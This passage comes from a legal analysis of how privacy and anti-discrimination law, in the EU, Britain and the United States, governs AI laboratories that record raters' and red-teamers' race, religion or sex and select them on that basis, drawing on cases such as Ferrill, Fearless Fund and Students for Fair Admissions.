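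The permission fits some uses of rater data better than others. A laboratory might suspect that its reward model agrees less often with Muslim raters than with others, and that the finished chatbot gives Muslim users worse advice as a result. Checking this looks like bias detection, and it requires knowing which raters are Muslim, because invented people can't supply real preferences. Testing whether the chatbot marks down invented job candidates with Muslim names doesn't require anyone's actual religion, so collecting raters' religion for that test would fail the first condition. The case is weakest for recording religion just to make the panel resemble the population, unless the laboratory can connect an unrepresentative panel to a bias of the required kind.

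The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet, because a vendor usually collects the raters' details and passes them to the laboratory. The regulation doesn't define "other parties", and a lawyer could argue that a vendor working strictly on the laboratory's instructions isn't one. Publishing each rater's religion alongside their judgments, as PRISM does, would be much harder to reconcile with the condition. PRISM's participants gave consent, and a project that wants to release such data in Europe will probably need its raters' consent too.

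In January, Europe's data protection authorities recommended that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards (National Law Review, 2026). The final text uses the words "strictly necessary" for both groups of companies. The wording of Article 9 of the GDPR could still change, because a separate bill to amend the regulation was before the EU's legislators in July (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

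### Monitoring in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's list of special categories after leaving the EU, but the AI Act doesn't apply there. An older exception in Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 permits some of the same uses. It lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not political opinions, to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups.

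The exception does not cover processing for decisions about a particular person, and anyone can give written notice that they want the organisation to stop using their data. A laboratory could therefore use ethnicity data to compare applicants' pass rates on its screening test, but not to decide which applicant gets the next place. American employers use a tear-off sheet to keep demographic data separate from hiring decisions in a similar way, but in Britain this separation is a condition of holding the data. The Equality Act 2010 also restricts questions about health before a job offer, with an exception for monitoring diversity.

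### State privacy law and the IBM photographs

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and most state privacy laws do little for raters. Virginia's and Colorado's exclude people acting in an employment or commercial context. The important exception is California's, which covers job applicants, employees and independent contractors. It requires larger businesses to tell these workers what information they collect and how long they will keep it. It also treats race, religion and health as sensitive information and lets people restrict some uses of it, but a business doesn't need their permission before asking for it.

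The lists in these laws overlap only in part:

| Trait | Regulation B bans the question | GDPR special category | Sensitive in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | No | No |
| Age | No | No | No |
| Health or disability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Political opinions | No | Yes | No |

Illinois has a much stricter law on biometric data. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must get a person's written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, and must publish a schedule for destroying such data. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. The Act expressly excludes demographic data, so a rater who ticks a box for her race has no claim under it, though she may have one if the vendor scans her face to verify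 her identity.

IBM found out that this law can apply to work on bias. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's system misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. The next year IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs intended to help researchers make facial recognition fairer. IBM took the photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where their owners had posted them under licences that allowed re-use. It then added measurements of each face, such as the distances between features, along with estimates of age and sex.

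Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM. A copyright licence lets others copy a picture, but it isn't the written release that the Illinois law requires from the person in it. IBM argued that the law excludes photographs. In 2020 a federal judge in Chicago let the main claims proceed, because measurements taken from a photograph can be a scan of face geometry. He didn't decide whether IBM had broken the law.

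Vance and Janecyk also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained the dataset. Both companies won in 2022, when a judge in Washington State found that their use of it had too little connection to Illinois. A good motive would not have helped them, since the Illinois law has no exception for research on bias. A laboratory that deals directly with its raters is better placed than IBM was, because it can ask them to sign a consent form.

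### When a few traits identify one person

Removing names doesn't make a demographic dataset anonymous. Suppose half of the 120 Black raters on the laboratory's panel of 1,000 are women, which leaves 60. If a fifth of those are 65 or older, 12 remain, and if one in fifty of those is Muslim, the expected number of older Black Muslim women is 0.24. This assumes the traits are independent, which isn't quite true. Most panels like this would have no such woman, but those that did would usually have only one. A neighbour who knows this woman took part can find her row in the published file and read every judgment she made, including those about religion and politics.

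Publishing only averages helps protect raters, but it can still reveal how one person rated an answer. Suppose the laboratory reports a group's average score for an answer whenever the group has at least ten members. In March, 11 raters average 3.0, for a total of 33. In April one of them has withdrawn, and the remaining ten average 2.8, for a total of 28. Both groups meet the minimum size, but anyone who knows who left can subtract the totals and learn that she gave the answer a 5.

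The usual remedies are to use broader categories, to release fewer traits together, and to let outside researchers work with the full file only under supervision. Broader categories hide disagreement within the merged group, a drawback that the EEOC's critique of its own boxes illustrates. In Europe, if someone could reasonably be expected to pick a rater out of the file, the file is still personal data and all the rules above still apply to it.

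Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. American employers must generally keep hiring records for a year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge. Article 4a requires deletion as soon as the bias is corrected, so a laboratory with employees in both the United States and the EU may need different schedules. It can keep totals for large groups much longer than the table linking each rater to a race or religion, but the totals will be of limited use if a rejected applicant later asks the laboratory to explain its decision about her.

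## Choosing raters and red-teamers by race or sex

A private laboratory that chooses raters or red-teamers by race has almost no defence under American law, even if it means well. The law is looser about sex, age and disability, partly because the main federal statute for freelancers covers none of them. The leading cases involve telephone callers, grant applicants and television contestants, so they apply to raters only by analogy, though the case about the callers is a close match.

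### Which law protects a rater

Title VII protects employees and job applicants at companies with at least 15 employees. Rating platforms usually sign raters up as independent contractors, but courts also look at how much control the company has over the work when they decide whether someone is an employee. A vendor that sets raters' hours, trains them and dismisses them for departing from a detailed rulebook may therefore count as their employer. Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination at work generally don't protect raters who really are contractors.

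| Law | Traits | Does it protect freelance raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Generally no |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Age, from 40 upwards | Generally no |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (rules on employment) | Disability | Generally no |
| Section 1981 | Race | Yes |
| Title VI | Race, colour, national origin | Possibly, if whoever recruits them takes federal money |

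A company that chooses raters by race can be worse off if they are contractors. Section 1981 applies to companies of any size, and a claimant doesn't have to go to the EEOC first. Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per person, while Section 1981 has no cap. Courts also read "race" in Section 1981 to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics, so the law may also cover a vendor that picks raters because they are Arab or Jewish.

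A freelance rater has much less protection for other traits. Section 1981 does not cover sex or sexual orientation, as Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Court* points out. It also protects only people "within the jurisdiction of the United States", which probably excludes an applicant in Manila.

State law fills some of the gap. California bars businesses from refusing to contract with someone in the state because of sex, religion or several other traits, and New Jersey has a similar rule. New York protects contractors in an employer's workplace, but this may not cover someone who rates chatbot answers at home. A vendor that recruits nationally will usually have applicants in all three states.

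Title VI matters mainly to universities. It covers employment mostly where a main purpose of the federal money is to provide jobs. But a university may recruit raters as research participants rather than employees, and a person it excludes because of race could argue that Title VI applies.

The rules on age and disability are also one-sided, which helps some projects. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the age statute allows an employer to favour older workers over younger ones. A laboratory could therefore reserve places for employees over 55 without breaking that statute, though reserving places for people under 35 would be risky. This freedom is useful because Petrova and colleagues found larger differences by age than by ethnicity. Likewise, someone passed over for not being disabled has no claim under the disability statute. An employer that wants disabled red-teamers may also invite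 applicants to say that they are disabled, as long as answering is voluntary and the employer uses the answers to benefit disabled applicants.

### What a rejected applicant has to prove

When a claim depends on circumstantial evidence, courts use a three-step method described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). The applicant first produces enough evidence to suggest a discriminatory motive, for instance that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her in suspicious circumstances. The employer then gives a legitimate reason. Finally, the applicant can try to show that this reason is a pretext. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* notes that courts use the same method for claims about age, disability and contracts under Section 1981.

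Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that a state agency had passed her over for a lesbian woman and then given her old post to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown that her employer was unusual in discriminating against majorities. Four other federal appeals courts had imposed or suggested a similar requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the requirement because Title VII protects "any individual", and sent the case back without deciding whether Ames should win. A White applicant who claims discrimination in hiring for a rating job now needs no more evidence than a Black applicant would.

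In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to the terms or conditions of her job, but that the harm need not be significant. The employee, a police sergeant, said that her department had moved her out of its intelligence division because the new commander wanted a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost a take-home car and a regular working week.

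This ruling affects how a laboratory divides work among the raters it has already hired. Suppose it assigns its female employees to provoke sexual abuse from a chatbot while their male colleagues rate recipes for the same wage. The women's work is more unpleasant, and they could describe to a court the kind of distress that arose in the red-teaming study on provincial universities.

A freelancer must meet a stricter test of causation than an employee. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black-owned television company said that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. Comcast gave commercial reasons, such as a lack of demand. The Supreme Court held that a claimant under Section 1981 must prove that she would have got the contract if her race had been different. Under Title VII, an employee can establish a violation by showing that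 race was one motive among several, although she gets no damages if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway.

An applicant who failed the vendor's screening test will usually lose under the *Comcast* rule, even if the vendor also had a racial quota. The rule helps the vendor much less when the applicant passed, because the quota may be the only reason for rejecting her.

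### Telephone callers chosen by race

The closest precedent is *Ferrill v. The Parker Group, Inc* (Alaimo, 1999), a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The Parker Group made phone calls for political campaigns. If a client asked, the company had Black workers call Black voters and White workers call White voters. The two groups used different scripts and sat in separate rooms. The earlier trial ruling, *Ferrill v. Parker Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 1997), described the theory that voters would identify more readily with voices of their own race.

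Shirley Ferrill, a Black woman, made such calls before the 1994 election and sued under Section 1981. The trial judge found no evidence that the company bore ill will towards anyone, but the company was still liable because liability under the statute requires only that a company based its decision on race. The Eleventh Circuit upheld an award of $500, which included compensation for humiliation. It struck out $4,000 in punitive damages because the company had acted with neither malice nor reckless indifference to her rights. A laboratory that adopted a racial quota today might find it harder to show that it had acted without reckless indifference or malice, because this decision is already published.

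A rating vendor that supplies Black raters at a laboratory's request is in much the same position as the Parker Group, which was liable even though it used race-matched calling only when clients asked for it. Ferrill worked for a temporary staffing agency, so she couldn't sue the Parker Group under Title VII, but she could still sue it under Section 1981.

Ferrill also got the work partly because of her race. The people a laboratory chooses may have claims too, although laboratories tend to worry about the people they turn away. If a vendor follows the *STAR* method and assigns racist attacks to Black red-teamers because they are Black, those red-teamers could make Ferrill's argument about job assignment, whether or not anyone else wanted the work.

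Good data on its own task would help the laboratory only if some defence made the data relevant, and the court found no defence for the Parker Group. The laboratory would at least be relying on evidence rather than a stereotype, so it would avoid Alaimo's criticism that the company had assumed a worker's race was directly related to her ability to do the job.

### Contracts open to one race

The Eleventh Circuit applied Section 1981 outside employment, to a grant contest, in *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund Management, LLC* (Newsom, 2024). The Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, offered $20,000 grants in a contest open only to small businesses at least 51 percent owned by Black women. An organisation that opposes racial preferences sued on behalf of three business owners who were not Black women.

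The fund argued that it was giving money away rather than making contracts. It had originally told entrants that its rules were "A CONTRACT", but deleted the phrase after the lawsuit began. Judge Newsom thought the wording made no difference. Winners received money and mentoring in return for letting the fund use their ideas, names and images for publicity. Such an exchange is a contract, and Section 1981 protects people who are trying to make one as well as people who already have. A rater who exchanges judgments for money easily fits this definition, even if the platform calls her a "participant" and her fee a "reward".

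The case also shows who might sue a laboratory. None of the three owners had entered the contest, and the court knew them only as Owners A, B and C. The majority found it enough that they described their businesses and their plans for the money, and said they would enter if the rules allowed it. A dissenting judge thought they had not shown a real injury. If the majority is right, an advocacy group could challenge a race-restricted rating project by finding one qualified member who is ready to do the work.

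The court found the contest substantially likely to be unlawful and ordered a preliminary injunction. The parties later settled. The decision binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, according to Patterson Belknap's *Fearless Fund Decision May Impact Race-Based Grantmaking* (2024). But vendors that recruit online will find it hard to avoid those states.

### Occupational qualifications

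Title VII lets an employer hire by religion, sex or national origin where the trait is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning it is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The exception does not cover race. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) still calls the exception narrow, and courts have accepted it mostly where safety or bodily privacy was at stake.

A laboratory that wants half of its employed raters to be women would therefore have to show that it needs women to do the work. A small difference between men's and women's average ratings is unlikely to be enough, and Lerner and colleagues found no detectable difference between their male and female raters' own opinions. The laboratory would have a stronger argument if it were studying women's own experience, such as how pregnant women react to a chatbot's medical advice. Even then, the relevant qualification for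 much of the work would be pregnancy, and many women would not meet it.

Some judges have tried to create a similar exception for race. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a prison boot camp to prefer a Black applicant for lieutenant. Experts had testified that Black inmates were unlikely to accept a harsh drill-sergeant regime unless some of the officers in charge were Black. Two years later, the same court refused to extend the exception to firefighters because it saw no compelling evidence that White firefighters would be ineffective. Alaimo and his colleagues declined to recognise any racial exception.

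A laboratory in Chicago could try to rely on the boot camp decision. But that case applied the Constitution to a government employer, and the evidence was about whether the programme could work. For most rating tasks, the evidence that race matters is much weaker. The laboratory would have a stronger argument if its project were narrow, such as testing for a kind of racist abuse that people outside the targeted group had repeatedly failed to recognise.

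Employers can't rely on business necessity either. Business necessity is a defence to disparate impact claims, and Title VII expressly bars employers from using it to justify intentional discrimination.

### Voluntary affirmative action

In two cases, the Supreme Court let employers favour a group to correct an imbalance in their own workforce. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum had reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers until their share of its skilled jobs matched their share of the local labour force. Black people made up about 39 percent of that labour force but held fewer than 2 percent of the skilled jobs. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county had promoted a woman over a man with a slightly higher interview score. No woman had held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs.

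Newsom summarises the resulting test as requiring a programme to address a manifest imbalance without unnecessarily trampling on other people's rights or absolutely barring their advancement. The Fearless Fund's contest failed this test because only Black women could enter. The fund replied that other businesses could look for money elsewhere, but Newsom rejected this argument because it would let anyone discriminate as long as somebody else did not.

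The laboratory's plan looks better in one way, since other applicants could compete for 880 of the 1,000 places. The laboratory can also point to an imbalance, but its purpose is a problem. Kaiser wanted to open skilled jobs to people whom employers and unions had long excluded, while the laboratory wants a dataset that resembles the country. The Parker Group lost this defence because it had matched callers to voters by race to improve its calls, not to correct an imbalance. A temporary programme is also easier to defend than a permanent one, and matching every new panel to the census would be permanent.

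A vendor could make a stronger case if it found that its own screening test had wrongly excluded Black applicants and invited those people back. It would then be offering a remedy to identifiable people, and it might not need to consider race if it invited everyone the faulty test had rejected. Newsom left open whether the *Johnson* test survived the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, so even a remedial plan now carries more risk.

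### Raters as a cast

Television producers have a defence that most employers lack. In *Claybrooks v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc* (Trauger, 2012), two Black men who had applied to star in *The Bachelor* sued under Section 1981. Every lead in the 24 seasons of the programme and its spin-off had been White. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the producers had deliberately chosen White leads to avoid putting off viewers who disliked interracial romance.

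Trauger dismissed the claim anyway. She reasoned that the First Amendment protects the content of a television programme, that producers can't make the programme without choosing a cast, and that forcing them to ignore race would change what the programme conveyed. The two men proposed an exception for programmes "about" a particular group, so that a Black family comedy could still hire Black actors, but Trauger thought courts had no workable way to decide which programmes qualified.

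Other judges have accepted similar arguments. According to Fortune's *To kill bias suits, companies lean on the First Amendment* (2014), a court held that BET's decision about how a presenter would look on camera was part of the channel's creative process. Proskauer's *Broadway ruling puts discrimination claims in the limelight* reports that the court in a later theatre casting case found *Claybrooks* instructive.

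A laboratory could argue that its chatbot's answers are speech and that choosing raters is part of composing them. It could also argue that raters are more like a newspaper's writers than like actors. Trauger relied on an earlier decision that protected a publisher's choice of writers to the extent that the choice affects what the newspaper prints, and raters affect what a chatbot writes.

The comparison is weak on the most important point, though. Viewers can see the race of the show's lead, so it is part of the programme, but a chatbot's users never see the raters. The laboratory would have to argue that race changes the content through the raters' opinions, and it could select people for those opinions directly. Newsom drew a similar distinction between message and status when the Fearless Fund said that its contest expressed a commitment to Black women. He said that a website designer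 may refuse to write a message she rejects but has no right to turn away customers because of who they are. He added that if excluding people by race counted as protected expression, so would every other act of race discrimination.

The Parker Group also argued that matching callers to voters was political speech, but it raised the point too late and the Eleventh Circuit did not decide it. *Claybrooks* is a trial court's decision and binds no other court. If its argument were used to defend a diverse panel, the same argument would also protect a laboratory that hired only White raters.

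### The comparison with surveys and clinical trials

Researchers routinely recruit by race and sex, so a laboratory could reasonably ask why collecting ratings should be any different. Pollsters fill demographic quotas, and PRISM's American and British samples matched the census on ethnicity. Since 1993, federal law has required the National Institutes of Health to make sure that the clinical research it funds includes women and members of minority groups.

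Section 1981 has no exception for research, so custom alone is not a defence. Under Newsom's definition, a paid survey is also a contract, because the respondent answers questions in return for money. Pollsters may rarely be sued because someone who misses out on a two-dollar questionnaire has little reason to sue, whereas a rater who loses several weeks of paid work has more.

Clinical trials offer only limited support for choosing raters by race or sex. The requirement to include women and minorities applies to research that the agency funds. It doesn't oblige a sponsor to turn others away, and a sponsor can often meet it by recruiting for longer or opening more clinics. Sex can also affect how the body handles a drug, which is a much more direct reason to recruit by sex than a difference in average opinions about chatbots.

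The comparison is most persuasive for projects that are themselves surveys. If a laboratory pays 1,000 people a few dollars each to say whether a joke is offensive, and publishes an estimate of public opinion, race is part of what it is measuring. The participants need no skill, and the work leads to no further opportunities. If the laboratory tests applicants, trains them and gives them work for months, it will look much more like an employer with a racial quota.

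### The EEOC's position in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 guidance, the EEOC said that Title VII has no exception for an employer's interest in diversity, and that a client's preference doesn't create one. This is close to what the Eleventh Circuit held about the Parker Group. Employers that followed the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines in good faith could use them as a defence even if a court later found their programme unlawful. The agency rescinded those guidelines in June 2026, so an employer that starts a programme now doesn't have that defence.

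The agency has also changed which cases it pursues. *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims* (Covert, 2026) reports that investigators are quickly closing other complaints to look for the kinds of cases that Andrea Lucas, the agency's chair, most wants. The total number of lawsuits remains small. In its annual review, the law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 suits over substantive issues in the year to September, plus at least a dozen to enforce subpoenas.

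In November 2026 the EEOC sued Sponsors for Educational Opportunity for documents, as Ward (2026) reported in *EEOC sues for documents from law firm internship program*. The group helps thousands of young people a year with their education and careers, including students who want to go to law school. A demand for documents isn't a finding of discrimination, but it suggests that the agency will investigate organisations that help to supply candidates, as a rating vendor does for a laboratory.

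Companies that use only freelancers face less risk from federal officials, because the EEOC doesn't enforce Section 1981. They are more likely to be sued by an organisation like the one that sued the Fearless Fund, and a change of government in Washington wouldn't remove that risk.

### Britain's occupational requirement

British law starts from a similar rule. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) explains that the employer's intention doesn't matter in a claim of direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment. The Equality Act 2010 also applies to people who contract to do work personally, including many freelancers.

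The British exception is wider than the American one. An employer may require a particular characteristic, including race, if the nature or context of the work makes it an occupational requirement and the requirement is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A London laboratory could argue that it needs ten Black women to investigate how a chatbot responds when Black women describe racist treatment by doctors. It would need to explain why other people couldn't do the job and why it needed ten.

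The exception doesn't suit a demographic quota. If 120 raters must be Black and the other 880 do exactly the same work, the work can't require a Black rater. The laboratory's requirement applies to the panel as a whole, but the Act's wording refers to the person who does the job. British employers may also prefer someone from an under-represented group over an equally qualified candidate, but they must decide case by case and can't adopt a policy of always favouring that group.

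### Five ways to fill the panel

The American laboratory still has only 40 of the 120 Black raters it wants, and hundreds of other applicants have passed the test. All of them are freelancers in the United States, so Section 1981 applies.

**Wider outreach.** The vendor keeps its usual advertisements, adds notices at historically Black colleges and through Black professional associations, and accepts applicants in the order in which they pass. If this brings in 35 more Black raters, 35 other people miss out because more people applied. Those 35 people would have weak claims because the vendor didn't consider race when deciding on any applicant. Their claims could be stronger if the vendor told only Black people about the work or stated a racial preference in the notices. Even with the additional raters, the laboratory would still be 45 raters short of its target.

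**A reserved quota.** The vendor holds 120 places for Black raters and stops accepting others at 880, which leaves 80 places empty. Without the reservation, it would have accepted 960 others. If it works through a queue, the 881st to the 960th of those applicants can prove from its records that they would have got the work but for their race, and they have very strong claims. The 1,500th would have been too late anyway, so she would probably get no damages under *Comcast*, though she might obtain an order against using the quota in future projects. A lottery would make individual losses harder to prove, because nobody could show that she would have got one of the 80 places. The Supreme Court left open in *Comcast* whether losing an equal chance is enough by itself.

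**A screening filter.** The vendor fills 920 places through open recruitment, then posts a second study for 80 people that is visible only to raters whose profiles say they are Black. This excludes everyone else, as the Fearless Fund's contest did, so a court that followed Newsom would probably find it unlawful. Fewer people would complain, because most would never learn that the study existed. But the filter remains in the platform's records, and a rater who discovered it wouldn't need to have applied to sue. Newsom said that the law doesn't require people to enter a competition when they are certain to be rejected.

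**Closing each group when it is full.** Market researchers often cap every group and tell later applicants that the study is full. This has the same legal problem as the reservation, and it can also exclude the people the laboratory wanted to include. If 200 qualified Black raters apply for the next panel, the vendor turns away 80 of them because they are Black, which it could hardly call affirmative action. Any applicant whose group is full has a strong claim if other places are still open.

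**Higher pay for a scarce group.** The vendor accepts anyone who passes but offers Black raters $30 an hour and everyone else $20. This design turns nobody away because of race, but it could produce the most claims. Section 1981 covers the terms of a contract as well as the chance to make one. If the higher rate attracts 120 Black raters in a pool of 1,000 and each person works ten hours, the other 880 each lose $100, for a total of $88,000, and payroll records prove the full amount. The vendor could lawfully offer everyone $30 instead, which would cost the laboratory another $88,000.

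## What Students for Fair Admissions means for rater pools

Until 2023, American universities could defend considering an applicant's race by arguing, much as the laboratory does, that a group benefits when its members have different backgrounds and points of view. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*). The decision doesn't directly govern a private laboratory, but a racial quota for raters shares most of the faults the Court found in university admissions. A public university that adopted such a quota would almost certainly lose in court.

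### The Harvard and North Carolina programmes

The older cases already ruled out quotas. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the Court rejected a medical school's practice of reserving 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants, but Justice Powell accepted that a university could consider race to assemble a diverse class. The Court adopted his view in 2003, in two University of Michigan cases. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* it upheld the law school's programme, because staff read each file as a whole and race was one possible "plus" among many. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* it struck down the undergraduate programme, which automatically gave every applicant from an underrepresented minority 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. The laboratory's 120 reserved places resemble the medical school's 16, so a public university couldn't have defended such a quota even under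 *Grutter*.

Harvard and North Carolina considered race without using a quota or fixed points. At Harvard, a first reader scored each applicant in several categories and could consider race in the overall score. The admissions committee watched the racial mix of the class as it took shape, and race was one of four facts on the list the committee used to make the last cuts. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), readers at North Carolina had to consider race and could give an applicant a substantial plus for it.

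Six justices held that the programmes were unlawful. *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024) sets out the reasoning in Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion. Roberts found that the universities' aims were too vague for a court to measure and that their racial categories were too crude to serve those aims. He also found that the programmes disadvantaged some applicants because of race, stereotyped others, and had no date or benchmark for stopping. He did not formally overrule *Grutter*, though Justice Thomas wrote that the Court had done so in effect. Governments may still use race to remedy specific, unlawful discrimination or to prevent racial violence in prisons.

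### Which organisations the decision binds

The University of North Carolina lost under the Equal Protection Clause, which binds public bodies. Harvard is private, but it takes federal money and so lost under Title VI, which the Court reads as forbidding the same racial classifications as the Constitution. The decision therefore binds a state university that recruits raters. It also binds a private university with federal grants, at least if the university recruits raters as research participants.

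A private laboratory without federal grants is outside both rules. Selling a chatbot to a government agency doesn't usually change this, because Title VI covers financial assistance rather than ordinary purchases. But federal contracts contain their own anti-discrimination clauses. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (April 13, 2026)* reports that IBM agreed in April 2026 to pay $17,077,043 to settle allegations that it had violated such clauses. The government had investigated under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain federal money through false claims. The settlement gives a laboratory with federal customers another reason to avoid racial quotas, although it is not a court ruling and did not apply *SFFA*.

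### From Title VI to private employers

Justice Gorsuch suggested a more direct way to reach private companies. In a separate opinion that only Thomas joined, he argued that the words of Title VI were enough to decide Harvard's case. The statute forbids discrimination "on the ground of" race in a federally funded programme, and Gorsuch read this as a ban on treating any individual worse even partly because of race, whatever the reason. He noted that Title VII, the employment statute, uses nearly the same language. He also relied on *Bostock v. Clayton County*, his 2020 majority opinion, which held that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men discriminates because of sex, since it would have kept a woman who was attracted to men.

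Gorsuch's reading would be harsher than strict scrutiny because it would allow employers no justification. It is hard to reconcile with *Weber* and *Johnson*, which allow some voluntary affirmative action by employers, and a majority of the Court has not adopted it.

The argument doesn't apply directly to Section 1981, the statute that protects freelance raters, because its wording is different. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", and the Court held in 1976 that it protects White people too. According to *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard*, a guide from NACUA, the association of university lawyers, the Court has generally assumed that Section 1981 follows the constitutional standard. If so, a laboratory could in theory argue that its quota served a compelling interest, but that defense would be unavailable if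 courts read the statute as Gorsuch reads Title VI.

### A public university with the same shortage

Suppose a state university wants a panel of 1,000 paid raters like the laboratory's. It can find only 40 Black raters, so it reserves 120 places for Black raters and turns away a White applicant who passed the test. If she sues, the university has to satisfy strict scrutiny.

The university's best argument is that its aim is measurable. Harvard wanted to train future leaders and promote understanding between races, and Roberts saw no way for a court to tell when it had succeeded. But the effect of having too few raters from one group can be calculated. If 60 percent of Black adults and 40 percent of other adults find a joke offensive, then on average 40.8 percent of a panel that is 4 percent Black will find it offensive. For a panel that is 12 percent Black, the average will be 42.4 percent,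 which is the correct figure for a population that is also 12 percent Black.

The quota may also achieve little, because a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, nearly twice the 1.6-point error caused by the shortage. The quota matters more if the university wants to report Black raters' opinions separately. The margin of error on the 60 percent figure for Black raters is about 15 points with 40 of them and about 9 with 120. A university that gave this reason would be asking for enough Black raters to measure their views, and that number doesn't depend on their share of the population.

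The Court has accepted very few aims as compelling, however, and a measurable aim isn't necessarily one of them. Anderson notes that even before 2023, diversity had never passed strict scrutiny outside higher education. An exact target can also look like racial balancing, which the Court has long forbidden. Roberts objected to Harvard's "numerical commitment" because the Black share of its admitted students had stayed between 10.0 and 11.7 percent for ten classes. The university's rater panel would be 12 percent Black every time, by design, but without such a number the university couldn't answer the objection that its aim is vague.

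The university also could not easily deny that it used race against people. Roberts called admissions "zero-sum" because a preference for some applicants necessarily disadvantages others. The White applicant could have filled one of the 80 places that the reservation leaves empty, so she has lost $200, or ten hours' pay at $20 an hour. An online survey that accepts every volunteer and then compares the groups would avoid this objection because nobody would lose a place.

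How much the lack of an end point matters depends largely on whether the panel is a single study or a permanent service. *Grutter* had required an eventual end to racial preferences and predicted that universities wouldn't need them in 25 years. Harvard and North Carolina admitted that they had no end date in mind. A single study ends when the last rater finishes, but a developer that retrains its models may want a new panel every few months. The university could promise to drop the racial target if, say, three panels in a row found no gap larger than 2 points between groups. A court could check whether that condition had been met, but the promise would not make the earlier quotas lawful.

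The university would have more trouble with its categories. Roberts said that a single box for Asians was overbroad, because a university could admit plenty of East Asians and hardly any South Asians and still count itself diverse. A panel with 60 places for Asian raters could likewise fill them all with Chinese Americans. La Noue recounts in *The Widening Effect of Students for Fair Admissions* Gorsuch's complaint that officials had devised the standard boxes without help from anthropologists or other experts. Federal regulators had warned against using those boxes to decide who could take part in federal programmes. The university could reply that it needs categories with national totals it can match, but the census also counts Chinese and Indian Americans separately. Adding targets for these narrower groups would make the shortage of raters worse.

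Finally, a court would ask whether the university had tried other methods. Under the earlier cases, a university had to show that no race-neutral approach would work about as well at a tolerable expense. A university that had advertised on only one platform would find this very hard to show.

### Whether a quota assumes that race predicts views

The objection about stereotyping is the most damaging to a rater quota. Quoting *Grutter*, Roberts wrote that universities may not assume that minority students "always (or even consistently) express some characteristic minority viewpoint". A laboratory that recruits Black raters to get a Black perspective seems to assume this. Its position is in one way worse than Harvard's. Students contribute to a university in many ways besides their opinions, but a rater contributes only judgments, so her race can matter to the laboratory only if it helps predict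 them.

Survey researchers can reasonably reply that a survey asks people what they think instead of assuming it. If 72 of the 120 Black raters find a joke offensive and 48 don't, the dataset records the disagreement. A balanced panel can even disprove a stereotype. Lerner and colleagues could report no detectable racial difference in raters' own opinions only because they knew the raters' race. The claim that groups differ on average is also much weaker than the belief Roberts condemned, because members of each group can still disagree widely.

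For years, the federal government's main health examination survey oversampled Black, Hispanic and Asian people so that it could report reliable figures for each group, and it paid participants. No court appears to have held this unlawful. If the stereotyping objection applied to every study that selected people by race, it would apply to that survey too.

But the reply is a better reason for a laboratory to record race than to turn someone away because of it. A quota improves the panel's overall result only if race is related to the answers, so a laboratory that uses one is relying on race to predict answers, even if only their average.

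A laboratory that chooses raters by race may not be able to justify doing so by showing that its predictions about racial groups are accurate. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) discusses a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court stopped an employer from charging women more for their pensions, although the women lived about five years longer than the men on average. The Court applied Title VII and said that "even a true generalization about the class" was not a good enough reason. The pension plan charged each woman according to a prediction about women, whereas a laboratory records what each rater says. But it records nothing from a White applicant whom it turned away because of what people of her race can add to an average.

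The strongest objection to the reply is that paid work is a benefit, so a laboratory that pays its raters several weeks' income is distributing a benefit as well as measuring opinion.

The laboratory could avoid predicting anyone's views by relying on Coyne's argument about authority, under which a representative panel is valuable even if all groups agree. But it would then be balancing the panel by race for its own sake, which the Court also rejects. Coyne prefers random selection, which avoids this problem.

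### Experience and indirect selection

Roberts left universities some room to consider how race has affected an applicant. Admissions staff may read an essay about discrimination or inspiration, as long as they judge the student by her experiences as an individual. They might give a student who overcame racism credit for her determination, but not for being Black.

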